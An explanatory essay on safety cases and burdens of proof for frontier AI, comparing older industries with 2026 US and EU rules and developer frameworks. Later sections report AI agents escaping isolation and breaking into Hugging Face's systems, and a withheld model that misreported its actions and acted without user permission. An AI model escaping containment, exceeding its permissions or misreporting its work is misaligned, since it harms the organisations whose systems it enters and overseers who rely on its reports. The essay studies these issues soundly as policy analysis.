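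Nuclear regulators partly address the problem of determined attackers. The NRC specifies the kind of attack that a power plant's guards must be able to defeat, and tests the guards with mock assaults. An AI regulator could similarly specify the skill, time and money of the attackers that a model's safeguards must resist. The comparison is limited because thousands of people could repeat a successful attack on a model from home, which isn't true of an attack on a power plant.

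HSE uses a chemical site's safety report to plan five years of inspections, but an AI developer may replace its model within months, so the model's safety case could soon be out of date. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes one margin for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model and another for a certain amount of further training. The developer needs a new safety case once it has used up either margin. This avoids rewriting the argument after every small change, but it only works if the developer can predict how much those changes will improve the model's abilities.

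A boilermaker chooses the thickness of the steel by calculating how much pressure it will bear. AI developers choose the data and the training method, but they then have to run tests to find out what the model can do, because nobody can yet derive a model's behaviour from its design.

In some ways, though, AI is easier to study than older technology. Developers can make exact copies of a model and run them through the same simulated emergency thousands of times without hurting anyone, whereas testing a boiler until it bursts destroys it. They can also examine and alter the model's internal workings while it runs. If they host the model themselves, they can withdraw every copy within hours, which no aircraft manufacturer can do with its fleet.

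### What self-driving cars can teach

Self-driving cars are the closest match to frontier AI among the systems that regulators already approve through safety cases. They use machine learning and meet situations their designers didn't foresee, but they have a single purpose and their worst failures are usually visible.

| | Steam boiler | Self-driving car | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to fail | Mostly known | Many known; unusual traffic situations keep adding more | Researchers still find new kinds |
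| Use | Steam for one building | Driving on specified roads in specified conditions | Almost anything a user asks |
| Operating history | Two centuries of boilers | Years of road tests and some passenger services | Often months for each model |
| Attackers | Rare | Occasional | Constant |
| New versions | Years apart | Frequent software updates | New models within months, with changes in between |
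| Insight into the design | Engineers can calculate its strength | Partly conventional, partly learned | Mostly learned |

The American standard UL 4600, first published in 2020, was an early attempt to specify a safety case for self-driving vehicles. The developer has to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe throughout its life, with attention to machine learning, maintenance and the people around the vehicle, but the standard doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe particular road tests. It includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes, which help the developer avoid gaps in the argument. It also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements after release that would reveal whether a claim in the safety case is wrong. For example, a developer that claims its car almost never misses a pedestrian has to keep looking for cases where the car does.

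The United Nations has now taken a similar approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which summarizes the proposal for the second, manufacturers must have a safety management system and a documented safety case, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after release. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* explains that the management system, the company's own procedures for controlling risk, must cover the driving system's entire life cycle. These requirements are close to what Feakins and colleagues want from AI developers.

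The law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists three more requirements. The management system must be audited, the vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning as it drives. The last requirement prevents such learning from making the vehicle on the road different from the one described in the safety case.

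The drafters deliberately gave tests a smaller role. In March the Japanese official who co-chaired their group said that the rules relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report from GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft set no single measure of performance. So governments have accepted that they can rely largely on a safety argument when testing can't show that a system is safe. Their acceptance doesn't show that the approach works, and the rules are only a few months old. Bennett Jones points out that Canada, for one, must pass its own regulations before the rules bind anyone there. The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*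 as "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same benchmark. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or drowsy. If careful and competent drivers kill people half as often as the average, testing a self-driving car would take 550 million miles instead of 275 million, so showing that it is safe would rely even more on argument.

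Frontier AI has no equivalent of the careful and competent driver, because no human does the job of answering millions of strangers on every subject. A developer could instead compare its model with what people can already find through search engines and other AI models. But each new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release increased the danger by 5 per cent and regulators accepted each increase as small, the danger would double after about 14 releases:

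1.05^14 ≈ 2.

A fixed baseline, such as what people could do without any AI, would prevent this.

Releasing self-driving cars in stages also lets a regulator stop them if the release goes badly, as California did in 2023 when it suspended the robotaxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. A frontier AI developer that releases a model in stages could make a new safety argument before each expansion. If it publishes the weights, it has to make the argument for all users and uses at once, because it can't recall the model afterwards.

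## What does the law require frontier AI developers to show?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor any American state requires developers to have a regulator accept their safety case before they release a frontier AI model. Britain does require this of oil platform operators before they begin operating. American state laws mostly require developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The EU requires them to assess and reduce the risks, and expects them to tell officials why the remaining risk is acceptable. Two proposals in Washington would let the government suspend a dangerous model, but the government would have to prove that the model was dangerous.

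These duties are easy to confuse. Suppose the boiler owner must publish a policy on relief valves and follow it. If the policy is that a fitter looks at the valve once a year, the owner complies by sending the fitter, even if the valve is too small. A duty to keep the boiler safe would make that owner liable, but an inspector would first have to discover the problem. Only a duty to demonstrate safety would require the owner to produce the flow calculation before lighting the burner.

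### American states: publish a policy and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessment of these risks.

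None of this sets a maximum level of risk for a model. A developer could comply with the law by publishing a framework with very high thresholds and following it. Unlike a British offshore operator's safety case, a Californian framework binds the developer without anyone having judged whether it is good enough.

SB 53 comes closest to regulating proof by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that called its model harmless while its own tests suggested otherwise could face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the attorney general would have to show that the statement was false or misleading, and statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. When the evidence is thin, a reassuring claim is hard to disprove, so a developer can usually make one without being able to prove it.

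New York almost went further by imposing a duty to be safe. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor and the legislature then agreed on amendments that removed this duty and brought the law close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even under the original version, the state would have had to prove that a risk was unreasonable.

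Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework can confirm that the developer ran every test it promised, but not that these were the right tests. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the outside bodies that verify and audit AI systems.

Developers can also limit their legal obligations by writing a separate framework to comply with the law. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements", and it serves as the company's framework for California and its public summary for the EU. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond those requirements. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic likewise wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps another "for real". A developer that makes stricter promises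 only in its other framework can drop them without breaching its duty to follow the legal one, although a misleading statement about either could still be unlawful.

### Europe: the developer must justify the remaining risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties come closer to requiring safety, but the article doesn't specify how far the developer must reduce the risk.

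The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills some of that gap for developers who sign its safety and security chapter. For each systemic risk, these developers define measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and explain which tier would make the risk unacceptable. They then assess the model, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find every risk acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that attackers get around.

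The Code uses a safety margin to account for uncertainty. A developer who can't measure a model's abilities accurately should act before the measured score reaches the limit, just as an engineer who can't measure a steel shell accurately specifies thicker steel. The less the developer knows, the larger the margin should be. But the Code doesn't specify how large, so a developer can decide that a small one is enough.

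The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in a Model Report. In it, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what margins it used, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would stop being true. The last item could be especially useful because officials would know what to watch for. For example, a developer might write that its argument holds only while nobody can run the model without its filters.

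So the developer bears the burden of proof, but it also does most of the judging, and it doesn't have to wait for the Commission to approve the report. Signing the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers who don't sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to mitigate that risk. It can also restrict a model or have the developer withdraw it. The Commission would therefore need more than an unconvincing Model Report before it could order changes on the ground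 of risk. HSE similarly needs evidence of a serious deficiency before it can shut down a chemical site that is already running.

### June 2026: approval without a published test

The US government has gone further than any of these laws, with less explanation. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Later that month OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

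A former White House adviser on AI criticised both decisions in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which opens by stating that its views are not connected with OpenAI's. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order creating an officially voluntary testing programme for frontier models. The adviser had predicted that the programme would work as compulsory licensing, and thought events had proved him right. His main complaint was that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. He expected officials to refuse every request for a general release unless they had a standard that reassured them.

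On this account, developers bore the whole burden of proof, and any doubt counted against them. The same is true of an applicant for an American nuclear licence, who must meet the imprecise standard of "reasonable assurance". But a nuclear applicant has regulations to comply with, can ask for a hearing and receives written reasons. AmerGen, for example, knew how thick the steel at Oyster Creek had to be. In June, AI developers had no published guidance on what to measure or how good the result had to be.

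The government's caution about a new kind of danger was still reasonable. Officials acted out of fear for security, and the adviser, who had written about catastrophic risks for the administration's own AI strategy, called the concerns serious and legitimate. As with the *Challenger* launch, wrongly going ahead could be far worse than a delay of a few weeks, so officials needed to be very sure that a model was safe, but they had no agreed way to establish that.

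A refusal becomes harder to justify as the weeks pass, because it does more harm. The adviser points out that developers recover much of the cost of training in the few months before rivals catch up. He also argues that nobody can work out what good safeguards look like without seeing how people use a model. If so, a refusal prevents developers from gathering the evidence that might end it. Giving the model to a few vetted companies first, as OpenAI seems to have done, solves part of this problem, but those companies may not use it as the public would. They may also be the companies that already have the most power, which worried the adviser more than the delay.

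Without a published test, an outsider who hears that a suspension has ended also can't tell whether the developer improved its safeguards, the officials changed their minds about the danger, or someone made a political bargain. Even a provisional list of tests, with pass marks labelled as guesses, would have shown developers what to aim for and allowed critics to suggest corrections.

### The FRONTIER Act and its two burdens

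In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would base a developer's duties on its size. Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years would have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with it. These requirements resemble those in the state laws.

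The largest developers, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan says the verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". No American state law requires an outsider to make this kind of judgment about a developer's framework.

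The bill also contains an acceptance criterion. In the text, US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), safeguards are acceptable if they are "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. This is much more permissive than it may sound. Suppose that a model will bring benefits worth $50 billion a year, and that a catastrophe would do damage worth $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe is below

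$50 billion / $1 trillion = 5 per cent.

A British regulator applying the ALARP principle would ask what else the developer could do to reduce the risk and what it would cost. The benefits test doesn't include these questions, so a developer with a very useful model could leave out a cheap safeguard and still pass. It also allows gains to one group to outweigh a danger to another.

It is less clear how sure the verifier must be. "Ensure" suggests near certainty, while "anticipated benefits" suggests a forecast. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence, and a new official in the Commerce Department would have to find them adequate. The department would also write minimum requirements for the assessments, which might establish a standard of proof. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards,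 unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This should discourage verifiers from approving everything, but it may also encourage them to recommend every remedy they can think of.

A verifier with doubts could prescribe corrective action, but only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, and that would require a different finding. If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

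The bill therefore places one burden of proof on the developer and a very different one on the government. If a developer failed to convince its verifier that the risk was acceptable, but the Secretary could not show that a catastrophe was imminent, the model would stay in use while the developer worked on the corrections. The developer could be fined if it broke its duties.

The FRONTIER Act is a long way from becoming law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has since been rewriting it, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. The July text would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. Trahan's new version would override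 only weaker state laws. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse, and she or someone else would have to reintroduce it, with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

### Anthropic's draft: first persuade a judge

In October Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers its own bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and let registered evaluators review them. According to CNA, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the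 Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, and that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

Anthropic's draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, but the model would keep running until a judge had heard the government's case. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. American judges can issue a temporary order within hours in an emergency, so the delay under Anthropic's draft might be short. But the government would have to assemble its evidence first, and the developer would hold much of it.

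Even if the judge applied the usual civil standard, more likely than not, it is unclear what would have to be proved. Suppose the evidence makes a judge 90 per cent sure that a model gives terrorists a one in 200 chance of killing more than 50 people this year. That is enough to prove that the risk exists. Whether the risk is large enough to justify an order depends instead on how safe the model must be, and neither published account of the draft gives a figure for that.

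There is a good argument for involving a judge, who would require evidence and give reasons. Stopping a model can cost a company billions and take a tool away from millions of people, and Anthropic had just experienced what officials could do without a published test. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

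The draft is also weaker than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in June. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft, with compulsory tests and the power to block or reverse a release if a model did not meet high safety standards. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design complies, and the FAA doesn't have to prove that a crash is imminent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out the thinking behind such legislation, also argues that transparency "alone is no longer sufficient". An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft put into practice the proposals in the framework the company had published earlier in the year.

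### The proposals of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) moved back towards the aviation model and outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on the speed at which AI improves AI, and a link between progress and safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the assessments would come before a developer trained a new model or used it internally, which partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases start too late. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. This would give people time to look for evidence of danger, and nobody would have to prove danger first for the wait to apply.

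The fifth principle matters most for the burden of proof. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could block the training or use of a model if its abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards. An official would only have to point to a missing safeguard, which is far easier than proving an imminent catastrophe. How much this helps would depend on the details. If the law required "adequate monitoring", for example, someone would still have to prove that the monitoring was or wasn't adequate.

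Mowshowitz supports the outline but doubts that the risk assessments would have much force. He asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they were good enough, and he can't see how to specify a risk report in a way that stops a reluctant company from gaming it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders reject the approach altogether and have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. If a ban is permanent, no evidence of safety would be enough to get a covered system approved.

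OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, call for shared safety standards and for limits on how far AI surpasses people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time its models were about to pass a capability threshold, and stop there if it couldn't. This puts the burden of proof on the developer more clearly than anything in American law.

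InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce this and what role governments would play, so for now a developer could end up judging its own safeguards. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text, together with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. So a model could become considerably more dangerous without reaching the next threshold, and its developer would not have to demonstrate anything. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from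 the company's internal code.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must do or show | Who must prove what | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a framework and a report on each model; follow the framework | The state: the developer broke its framework or misled the public | The model stays available |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same | The state: a breach | The model stays available |
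| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | In force; the Commission can enforce it | Assess and reduce systemic risks; justify why the rest is acceptable | The developer: the risk is acceptable. The Commission: serious concern, before it orders mitigation | A careful developer waits, but it judges its own doubts |
| US restrictions of June 2026 | Anthropic's suspension lasted nearly three weeks | Satisfy officials; no published test | In practice, the developer | No general release |
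| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In committee; under revision | The largest developers: safeguards good enough that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The developer: this, to a verifier. The Secretary: imminent catastrophic risk | Corrective action, but no suspension |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | Test, publish, let evaluators in | The government: a foreseeable, imminent risk, to a judge | The model stays available |
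| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Assess risks; keep safeguards in step with abilities | Depends on the legislation | Depends on the legislation |
| OpenAI's proposal | Proposal; no enforcer named | Sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold | The developer | No progress past the threshold |

### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer has finished a model that might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The model completes 52 per cent of the tasks in a test of the relevant skills. The developer's limit is 60 per cent, above which it would have to add strong safeguards before release. But after each of its last two models was released, users found better ways of prompting it, and the score rose by about ten percentage points. Outside experts estimate a 30 per cent chance that the new model would actually help an attacker. If it would, their best estimate of the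 chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people is 1 per cent per year, though a few put that chance as high as 20 per cent.

Under SB 53, the developer can release the model with its existing safeguards if its framework only requires comparing the score with the limit, since 52 is below 60. It must publish a summary of its assessment, and it would be unwise to claim there that the model can't help anyone make a weapon. If it reports that the model scored below the limit and explains how it ran the test, it has probably complied. The experts' 30 per cent affects the decision only if the framework gives it a role.

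Under the EU's Code, the developer has to add a safety margin for weaknesses in the test. The obvious margin is the ten points by which earlier scores rose:

52 + 10 = 62 per cent.

This is above the limit, so the developer must add the safeguards before going ahead, or find evidence that the score won't rise this time. A less careful developer could choose a margin of five points, get 57 per cent and release the model. It would have to defend that margin in its Model Report. An official who knew about the earlier models would have a strong objection, though perhaps only after the release.

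A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would compare benefits and risks. Suppose that the model should bring benefits worth $5 billion a year and that an attack would do $100 billion of damage, including the loss of life. On the best estimate, the expected damage is

0.30 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $0.3 billion per year,

so the benefits are far larger and the model passes. On the pessimistic estimate, it is

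0.30 × 0.20 × $100 billion = $6 billion per year,

and the model fails. A verifier who reads "ensure" strictly would use the second figure and prescribe stronger safeguards, while one who reads it loosely would use the first and approve. Even the strict verifier might not refer the model to the Secretary, because a risk that most experts put at 0.3 per cent a year is hard to call imminent. If the Secretary did suspend the model, the developer could use the experts' disagreement against the order at the hearing.

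The three rules also give the developer different incentives to run a better test, which would be expensive and might return a score of 65 per cent. Under SB 53, a developer with a score of 52 per cent can already release its model, so a better test could only hinder the release. Under the Code, an unreliable test requires a larger margin, so a developer that relies on one has to strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. It might then decide that the better test is worth the money.

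## What have frontier AI developers shown so far?

Frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks, test results, risk reports and at least one structured safety case. Outside reviewers have accepted some of the conclusions in these documents and found others poorly supported. Developers are fairly clear about which abilities call for safeguards, but much less clear about how much remaining risk is acceptable or how sure they must be before going ahead.

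### The standards that developers set themselves

OpenAI's main standard is in its Preparedness Framework, which has two capability levels. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, the model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too.

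In OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize," the word "minimize" suggests reducing a risk as far as possible, but "sufficiently" suggests stopping earlier. British law resolves the same tension with the cost test in ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). OpenAI specifies neither a cost test nor a probability, so its own reviewers have to decide in each case when the risk is small enough.

What a developer has to demonstrate also depends on how severe harm is defined. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 people or $1 billion. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage would be 20 times California's threshold but too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller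 harms, but the standard it has to meet applies to the larger ones. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

Anthropic has changed what it promises to show. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to develop an "affirmative case" if a model became good enough at AI research. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to "acceptable levels". The policy didn't define "acceptable", but it clearly gave Anthropic the burden of proof.

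Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, introduced risk reports. Unlike an affirmative case, which has to show that the risk is acceptable, a risk report can conclude that the risk is high and still be a good report. This makes it easier for the company to be honest, but the report doesn't by itself stop development or deployment. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and version 3.0 dropped that promise for cases where the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

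In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research organisation GovAI welcomes the risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

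Google DeepMind's wording is closest to that of the older industries. Its framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment, and provides for safety cases when a model reaches them. An internal body decides whether a case is adequate. British nuclear operators also need an "adequate" safety case, but they must satisfy an outside inspectorate.

### Scoring the frameworks

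Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the written commitments of 12 developers. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each developer on each criterion, which produced

12 × 65 = 780 scores,

and recorded the quotations and reasoning behind every one. Some criteria carried more weight than others in the totals.

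Anthropic had the highest total, 34 per cent, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a developer would score 54 per cent if it copied the best answer that any of the 12 had given on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
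| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The companies could improve most quickly on governance, because some have already written good rules that the rest could copy. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero.

Copying would help much less with risk analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining that level, and most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks. The frameworks are therefore weakest on setting an acceptance criterion and having a complete list of hazards, both of which are essential to a safety case.

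Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which companies often use for major decisions such as pausing development. A company that commits only to "consider" a pause can meet that commitment without pausing.

The scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do. They mostly reflect whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and the scoring involves judgement. The benchmark came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, so a developer with a different view of good risk management could score badly without being careless. The 2025 study predates Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's plans for safety cases.

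### Safety cases for training runs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to have isolated for a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was strong evidence against any claim that isolation alone would contain them. In August, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. The company wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment means that a model reliably acts as its developer intends. After another lapse in isolation on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

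During that halt, on 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation", ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The Chinese journalist Bu (卜) gives the most detailed summary in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation would cover three kinds of safeguard: training that discourages bad behaviour, isolation of the model, and live monitoring. For each, OpenAI lists evidence to collect and precautions to take. For example, staff should review the training data and keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered for too long, the run should stop automatically.

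Another member of the team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes up both in a "dissent report". The people responsible for the run must reply. The documents go to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

These vetoes affect the standard of proof. Because a run needs everyone's approval, whichever leader demands the most certainty in effect sets the standard. Suppose that a safety case contains a serious flaw and that each of three leaders has a 50 per cent chance of noticing it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them vetoes the run is

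1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5 per cent.

The price is some unnecessary delay. If each leader would wrongly veto a sound run 10 per cent of the time, the company would stop

1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27 per cent

of its sound runs. But three leaders who read the same safety case and the same dissent report are unlikely to judge independently. If the dissent report misses the flaw, all three probably will too.

OpenAI's proposal meets several objections that safety engineers have made to AI safety cases. It puts the argument before training instead of after, gives someone the job of looking for defeaters, and holds a named leader accountable for the result in their performance review. It also calls for a plan to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem, such as a new security weakness, that could invalidate the safety case.

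The proposal is still limited. The Indian Express reports that it covers only reinforcement learning, and not the use of models inside or outside the company. It doesn't appear to specify how much remaining risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the list a good aspiration that would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried out all of it. But he raises the familiar problem of completeness: he doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about relying on a list at all. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

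OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings "emergent complexity". This explanation is reasonable, since developers can't calculate a model's abilities in advance. The model also changes during a training run, so evidence gathered at the start is about an earlier version. That may be why OpenAI wants documentation before a run continues as well as before it begins.

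But a company can't breach an aspiration the way an operator can breach a licence condition. OpenAI says it is working on a framework to codify these practices, which could turn some of them into commitments outsiders could check.

A dissent report is only useful if its author feels free to dissent. Around the time of the proposal, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't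 settle that dispute, but even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe otherwise may write milder dissent reports.

### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extended the idea beyond training. It described three stages: research, use by the company's own employees, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates its safeguards at each one.

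During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet depend on the model's alignment. Once employees or customers use the model, OpenAI has to loosen the isolation, so its safety argument depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, the developer starts with a control argument and adds more of a trustworthiness argument as it gives the model more access. The evidence that justified one stage is not enough for the next, because a model that did no damage in a sealed environment may have had nothing to damage.

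OpenAI says that an internal advisory group may review its decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Stelling and colleagues criticised this kind of "may" in the frameworks. An outsider can't tell from it which decisions will be reviewed. In November, OpenAI also gave four outside groups access to assess its models during training and internal use, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

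The clearest example of a model that failed a review is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in late September. Mowshowitz quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission.

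This shows that safety tests can stop a release at OpenAI. It reveals much less about the company's standard of proof, because the tests found a definite fault. A company that released its models unless someone proved them dangerous might also have held this one back. OpenAI's decisions would reveal more in cases where its tests find nothing wrong but are too weak to show that the model is safe.

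The comparison with GPT-6 Astra also leaves the acceptance criterion unclear. If a new model does worse than the previous one, that is a good reason to investigate, but matching it is reassuring only if the previous model was safe enough.

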